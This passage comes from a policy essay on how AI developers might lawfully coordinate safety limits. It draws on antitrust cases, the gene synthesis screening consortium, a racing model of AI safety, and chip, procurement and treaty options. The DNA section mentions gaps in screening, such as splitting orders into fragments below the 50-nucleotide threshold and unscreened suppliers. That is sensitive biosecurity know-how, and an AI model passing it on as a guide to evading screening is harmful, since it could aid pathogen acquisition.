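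This case is much harder than that of a needlessly expensive test. The rule that excludes E addresses a real danger, because users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. That danger might justify stopping the release of a model that can shut down power grids, but it clearly doesn't justify stopping one that summarises documents. The members could therefore apply the rule only to models with a listed dangerous ability, and test E's models for it with the safeguards removed. They should also check whether people can already download an equally dangerous model, because if they can, blocking E's would add very little safety.

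The answer also affects E's customers. A start-up that built its product on E's free models would have to keep using an old model or pay A, B or C, which may sell a competing product.

### Safeguards for outsiders

D should certainly be able to join the body that writes the test, and people often cite *Allied Tube* as a reason for open membership. But open membership protects outsiders only if the body also limits how many votes one interest can gather. The fire protection association in that case was open enough for Allied to sign up 155 people shortly before a vote. Suppose large developers, small and open-weight developers, customers, independent researchers and insurers each hold a fifth of the votes. If the body counts everyone A pays as a large developer, A could recruit 155 people and still influence only a fifth of the votes. A rule that new members must wait a year before voting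 would also have stopped the steel makers.

The heater maker in *Radiant Burners* complained that the tests were not objective. Published criteria make that complaint easier to check, because D can compare its own results with the pass mark. Developers cannot publish the test questions, however, because a model trained on them might pass without being safe. The body could publish the abilities it tests for, the scoring method and the pass mark, while an independent laboratory kept the questions secret. The body should also set the pass mark before it sees any scores. If A later wants a higher mark, it should have to explain what danger the old one missed.

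Indian Head had a right of appeal, but it did not help. An appeal is more useful when the people hearing it did not write the rule, do not compete with the applicant, and have to decide quickly. A three-month wait may not matter much to a maker of electrical tubing, but D's model could be out of date by then. The reviewers could ask a second laboratory to repeat the disputed part of the test and give written reasons within, say, two weeks. If the model appeared to pose an immediate and serious danger, the rules could reasonably require D to hold it back in the meantime.

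Fair terms should cover the price of the test as well as permission to take it. In the earlier example, A, B, C and D could split the $120 million cost in proportion to their subscribers. If B and C are each as large as A, D would pay about $800,000 instead of $30 million, and the other three would each pay about $10 million more. They might object to subsidising a competitor, but they also benefit if D's model does not cause a disaster that leads governments to close the whole industry. The body could limit D to one or two subsidised tests a year so that it does not submit every minor update.

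*Radiant Burners* also supports a rule against members and suppliers agreeing to cut off developers that fail or refuse the test. Members may still publish which models passed, and a cloud company or an insurer may decide for itself how much that matters. If a model is so dangerous that nobody should supply its developer with chips, A, B and C can take their evidence to a public authority and ask it to act.

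Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, with members from companies and government, might eventually be the best place for work like Glasswing's. Such a body would have its own reason to adopt these safeguards, because it could have to pay D damages if A's employees misused their positions on its committees. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held a standards organisation liable for what its commercial members had done with its apparent authority. Good safeguards would reduce the risk of liability to D, but they would not prevent a suit by A's own subscribers, who could still complain that the members had agreed to make them wait.

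## Firms that stay outside and keep going

Firms outside an agreement can defeat its limit by carrying on as before. Makers of synthetic DNA have had this problem since 2009, when five of them agreed to check orders for dangerous sequences while other companies remained free not to.

### The DNA makers' agreement

Biologists can order a piece of DNA by sending its sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and posts it back. Most orders are harmless, but some viruses have genomes so short that a skilled person could order one in pieces and join them together. Five companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and promised to screen orders using a common protocol. They claimed about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity, according to Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* (2009).

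Members compare each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If a member finds a match, it investigates the customer and the intended use, then decides for itself whether to make the DNA. The members therefore follow a common standard but don't share a blacklist, which probably keeps their legal risk low.

*Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* reports that by 2026 the consortium had 36 member companies, which together still held about 80 per cent of the market. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, infers that about one order in five goes unscreened. The true figure may be lower, because a company can follow the protocol without joining the consortium.

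The consortium's coverage is much lower by number of companies than by sales. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) estimates that there are roughly 200 gene synthesis providers, so the consortium includes fewer than one in five of them. A terrorist needs only one small company that doesn't check orders, even if most honest customers buy from the large ones. The guide describes how its writers once had a short fragment of the Ebola genome delivered to their co-working office without being asked any questions.

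### What a non-member saves

Software that screens DNA orders flags about 5 per cent of them, and reviewing one flag can take several hours, according to *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis*. Suppose a company receives 1,000 orders and a specialist who costs $60 an hour spends three hours on each of the 50 flags. The reviews cost $9,000, or $9 per order. If the average order costs $100, a company that skips the reviews can undercut its competitors by 9 per cent. If the price falls to $30, it can undercut them by 30 per cent. *Safety by design* pointed out in 2023 that DNA was getting cheaper while screening was not.

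Members also lose sales. Gammack, in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, writes that screening delays some orders and occasionally forces a company to turn away revenue. A competitor that doesn't screen may then win those orders. Gammack runs a DNA company, so he has an interest in requiring his competitors to screen too, but his account is consistent with the costs of screening.

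Better tools have made it cheaper for DNA synthesis companies to screen orders. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) lists several free programs for checking sequences. Checking customers costs more, but IFP cites a study in which AI reduced the cost from $14.04 to $1.18 per customer. Even so, a company itself gains almost nothing by screening, because investigators would struggle to trace misused DNA to its maker.

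AI developers would have a much stronger reason to stay out of a coordinated limit than DNA makers have to stay out of their consortium, because a DNA maker that joins still fills nearly all its orders. Developer A would give up months of progress by joining a limit, and no software can reduce that loss. If Developer D stayed out, it could use those months to win A's customers.

### How far purchasing rules reach

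The US government published voluntary screening guidance in 2010 (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). In 2024 it required scientists with federal life sciences grants to buy only from companies that screened. President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025, and the White House issued it on 5 November 2026.

NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the new policy requires grant recipients to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software.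 An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The government thus puts pressure on suppliers through their customers, and this works even abroad. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had adopted a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) put the American share of synthetic DNA purchases at 30 to 40 per cent. They think a rule covering the whole American market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders, because foreign suppliers would comply to keep their American customers.

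The November policy covers only part of that market. Private laboratories, companies and individuals without federal money can still buy from anyone, and a supplier that serves only them has little reason to pay for screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but warned that an attacker could order many fragments shorter than 50 letters from different suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that it does not cover the benchtop machines that laboratories already own.

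Certification may also help attackers by revealing which suppliers screen. In IFP's model, screening achieves almost nothing while few suppliers do it, but becomes much more effective once 50 to 60 per cent do. That improvement depends partly on attackers not knowing which suppliers to avoid. IFP therefore advises against publishing a list of suppliers that screen, but grant recipients need some way to find out which are certified.

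A law that bound every supplier would avoid this conflict. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, could create one. NTI wants Congress to combine them and pass the result early in 2027. The EU is considering a similar law, with penalties of up to 5 per cent of worldwide revenue. China has no national rule, but two of its largest suppliers, BGI and Tsingke, belong to the consortium.

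Many of the companies that screen voluntarily now want governments to make screening compulsory. In June 2026 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis also signed a letter asking Congress to do so, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. Mehta and Hopkins warn that large suppliers may benefit from rules that smaller ones find expensive. But in seventeen years the consortium has not managed to recruit the rest of the industry.

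### The likely outsiders in AI

No coordinated limit existed in December 2026, so no developer had formally refused to join one. Amodei's plan for coordination between companies covers only democracies, so Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba would start outside it.

Open-weight developers, many of them Chinese, are also likely to stay outside an agreement and keep going. They cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. Axios reported that American developers and officials feared a slowdown would let China take the lead, because open-weight models there were catching up.

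Among the large American developers, Meta is the most likely to stay out, since it has not endorsed Amodei's plan. It is less clear whether Google and SpaceXAI would stay out, because their leaders praised the plan but neither company has promised to delay anything. Congress could bind all three by law, but not a developer in Hangzhou.

Chinese state media presented the proposal as a reaction to Chinese competition, according to Tom's Hardware. China Daily called it a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced" and said that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global". The complaint has some merit, although state media have obvious reasons to criticise an American company. Amodei's essay openly discussed slowing China's progress and widening the American lead, so a Chinese developer that believed him would expect to fall further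 behind if it cooperated.

Leakage to outsiders also works differently in AI than in DNA synthesis. A criminal who wants unscreened DNA has to find a careless supplier and may be caught while looking, so IFP hopes DNA makers can rely on uncertainty about who has joined. Members of an AI agreement cannot, because an outsider advertises its models to everybody and its training run may be dangerous even if all its customers are honest.

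### A six-month hold, worked through

The effect of a limit depends on how far behind the outside firms are and how they make progress. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind the frontier. The following illustration assumes the same lag for all outside firms and is not a forecast.

Suppose that A, B and C stop improving their models for six months, and that developers normally make one month of progress each month. The table compares each group's best model with the members' best model as of the day the hold begins.

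| | Start | Month 4 | Month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members, without a hold | 0 | 4 months ahead | 6 months ahead |
| Members, during the hold | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Outsiders that progress independently | 4 months behind | Level | 2 months ahead |
| Outsiders that only learn from members' models | 4 months behind | Level | Level |

Independent outsiders, who start four months behind, catch up after four months and are two months ahead of the members when the hold ends. Without the hold, the world's best model would by then have been six months ahead of the starting point instead of two, so the hold still delays the frontier by four months, the length of the outsiders' initial lag. A year-long hold would also delay it by four months, but would leave the members eight months behind.

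If outsiders instead advance only by learning from members' models, for example through the distillation that American developers complain of, the hold delays the frontier by the full six months. The outsiders reproduce the members' best model in four months, which ends the members' lead, and then have nothing left to copy. Real outsiders probably advance partly by copying and partly on their own. If they could progress at half speed without a model to copy, they would be one month ahead of the members at month six.

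Members could slow copying further by holding back releases as well as training. If their best released model were two months behind their best internal one, outsiders that can learn only from released models would stop two months behind the members' best internal model.

Four months is also an average for one group of developers. If D were a closed American developer one month behind, and progressed independently, the six-month hold would delay the frontier by only one month. Members should therefore worry most about their nearest competitor, even if it has few customers. A developer's lag on general benchmarks may also differ from its lag in a particular dangerous ability, such as hacking. A developer with too few chips may match the members' best model but be unable to serve many users.

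### What a race does to safety

Felstead cites Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman for the claim that enmity between developers can increase the danger of an AI disaster. Their 2013 paper, *Racing to the Precipice*, uses a simple mathematical model to show why.

In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster.

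A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* measures enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins as long as the win is safe, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of its closest rival by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can overtake it by choosing slightly less than *s* − *Δ*, which is also roughly the rival's expected payoff from doing so. If the rival lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is better only if *s* is greater than *Δ*/*e*, so the leader chooses *Δ*/*e*, or full safety if its lead is large enough. The leader can therefore be careful in proportion to its lead, but less so when its rivals are hostile.

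If no team knows any capability, even its own, each must weigh making a win safer against making it less likely. They all choose a safety level of *μ*/(*ne*), capped at 1. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster when *μ* and *e* are both 1. When capabilities are known, the capability gap between the top two teams averages 1/(*n* + 1).

| | Capabilities unknown | Capabilities known |
|---|---|---|
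| Two teams | 50 per cent | 67 per cent |
| Five teams | 80 per cent | 83 per cent |

More teams make the race more dangerous because the leader is likely to have a smaller lead. This supports a coordinated limit. If A, B and C acted as one team, there would be three competitors instead of five. With capabilities unknown, the chance of disaster would then fall from 80 to 67 per cent. The comparison is rough because it treats the three together as no stronger than D.

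Knowing about one another's progress increases the danger, because teams that discover they are close in capability have a reason to cut safety. Whether this is an argument against evaluators depends on what they disclose. An evaluator that confirms only that A has kept its promise does not tell B how capable A's model is. A, B and C need some information to trust one another enough to stop racing.

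In the model, a long hold may also have a serious drawback. In the illustration with independent outsiders, the members give up a four-month lead and end up two months behind. Developers in a close race can do little safety work without falling behind, so the race that follows may be more dangerous than the one the members interrupted. The hold is worth this risk only if the members use the time to fix a problem permanently.

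The percentages mean little because the model assumes that the first powerful AI decides everything and that safety only slows a team down. But developers release many models, and some customers will pay more for a safer one. If safety helps a developer sell its models, the developer has less reason to cut it.

### Cutting off chips and cloud computing

The most direct way to slow an outsider is to deny it the computing power it needs to train models. A, B and C might agree to stop buying from any cloud company that rents chips to D. That would be a boycott, and they would probably lose in court.

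Under *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), AI developers could not safely organise a boycott to punish an outsider for distilling their models. In that case, dress designers who were losing sales to cheap copies agreed not to supply shops that sold them. The Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal, and that it would not have been justified even if the law had prohibited the copying.

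A government could impose the condition instead. Congress could require cloud companies to rent large numbers of chips only to developers whose models had passed a safety test. A, B and C could lobby for such a law together, as long as they did not apply the condition themselves in the meantime.

Conditions on new chips don't affect chips that D already owns, just as the November DNA policy doesn't cover old benchtop machines. A Chinese developer could also use domestic chips. Controls might still slow that developer down, but they could also make it more hostile, and greater hostility makes the race more dangerous in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model.

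### Using the government's purchasing power

Federal agencies could buy AI only from developers that accept the safety test, and require their contractors to do the same. The BIOSECURE Act, which became law in December 2025, takes this approach to biotechnology. According to Mondaq's *BIOSECURE And The Shift To Secure Biotech Supply Chains*, the Act will bar agencies from giving contracts or grants to organisations that use equipment or services from designated biotechnology companies in federally supported work. A similar rule for AI could cost D far more than its direct sales to the government.

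However, officials will designate companies under that Act partly for their ties to foreign adversaries. If the aim is to get D to accept a safety test, D needs to know that passing it will restore its access. A rule that excludes a Chinese company whatever it does gives the company no reason to slow down.

Purchasing rules are also likely to work less well for AI than for DNA. Most people who pay for a chatbot, unlike universities, do not depend on federal grants. A company that gives away its model has no sales to lose and can keep training even if its users switch to other models.

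The members face little antitrust risk if the government writes the rule and decides who qualifies. The risk returns if the members jointly ask banks or hospitals to stop buying from D. A could tell a hospital why A thinks its model is safer, but it should not agree with B and C on which suppliers the hospital must avoid.

### Letting members resume

Members could instead agree that the limit ends if an outsider catches up. This would not slow the outsider, but it would let members resume once waiting no longer helps. In the illustration with independent outsiders, the first four months of the hold produce all the delay. If members resumed at month four, the world's best model at month six would be exactly as capable as under the full hold, and the members would be level with the outsiders instead of two months behind.

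However, the members should resume only when an outsider has clearly passed them. Outsiders that only copy also draw level at month four, but they would then stop, so a limit that ended at that point would give up two useful months. An independent laboratory should decide when an outsider has passed the members, but it might notice late. D would have a reason to hide its progress so that A, B and C kept waiting, and it could do so fairly easily until it released the model.

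A clause like this probably makes the agreement easier to defend in court, because customers would wait less. The original promise to hold back would still have all its legal problems, and the discussions the clause requires could add new ones. If A, B and C met to choose a joint date for their next releases, a court could treat that as a further restriction. The firms could reduce this risk by letting the laboratory announce that the limit has ended and then each deciding separately what to do.

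### An agreement between governments

Only governments can require developers in both the United States and China to slow down. If each country passed a law to carry out a treaty, the developers would need no agreement of their own. A direct agreement between Chinese developers and A, B and C would still be subject to Section 1 if it affected American customers.

Chinese developers would need a clear legal order from their government. Chinese vitamin C makers, sued in America for fixing prices, argued that their government had required them to coordinate. A jury found against them in 2013, and the trial court ordered them to pay about $147 million, including treble damages. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that American judges must carefully consider a foreign government's account of its own law but need not accept it. An appeals court dismissed the case in 2021 out of respect for Chinese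 law. A Chinese developer that slowed down because of an official's informal request could face years of similar litigation.

Screening DNA orders may be a better subject for a first agreement than the pace of AI. China has about 34 per cent of the world's DNA providers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, so customers could avoid an American rule by ordering there. The article recommends adding screening to the agenda of US-China AI talks because it is narrow, fairly easy to verify and places little burden on AI developers. An inspector can place a test order and see whether the supplier fills it. Checking that a developer has not started a secret training run is much harder, and to limit AI development each government would have to ask its own companies to give up far more.
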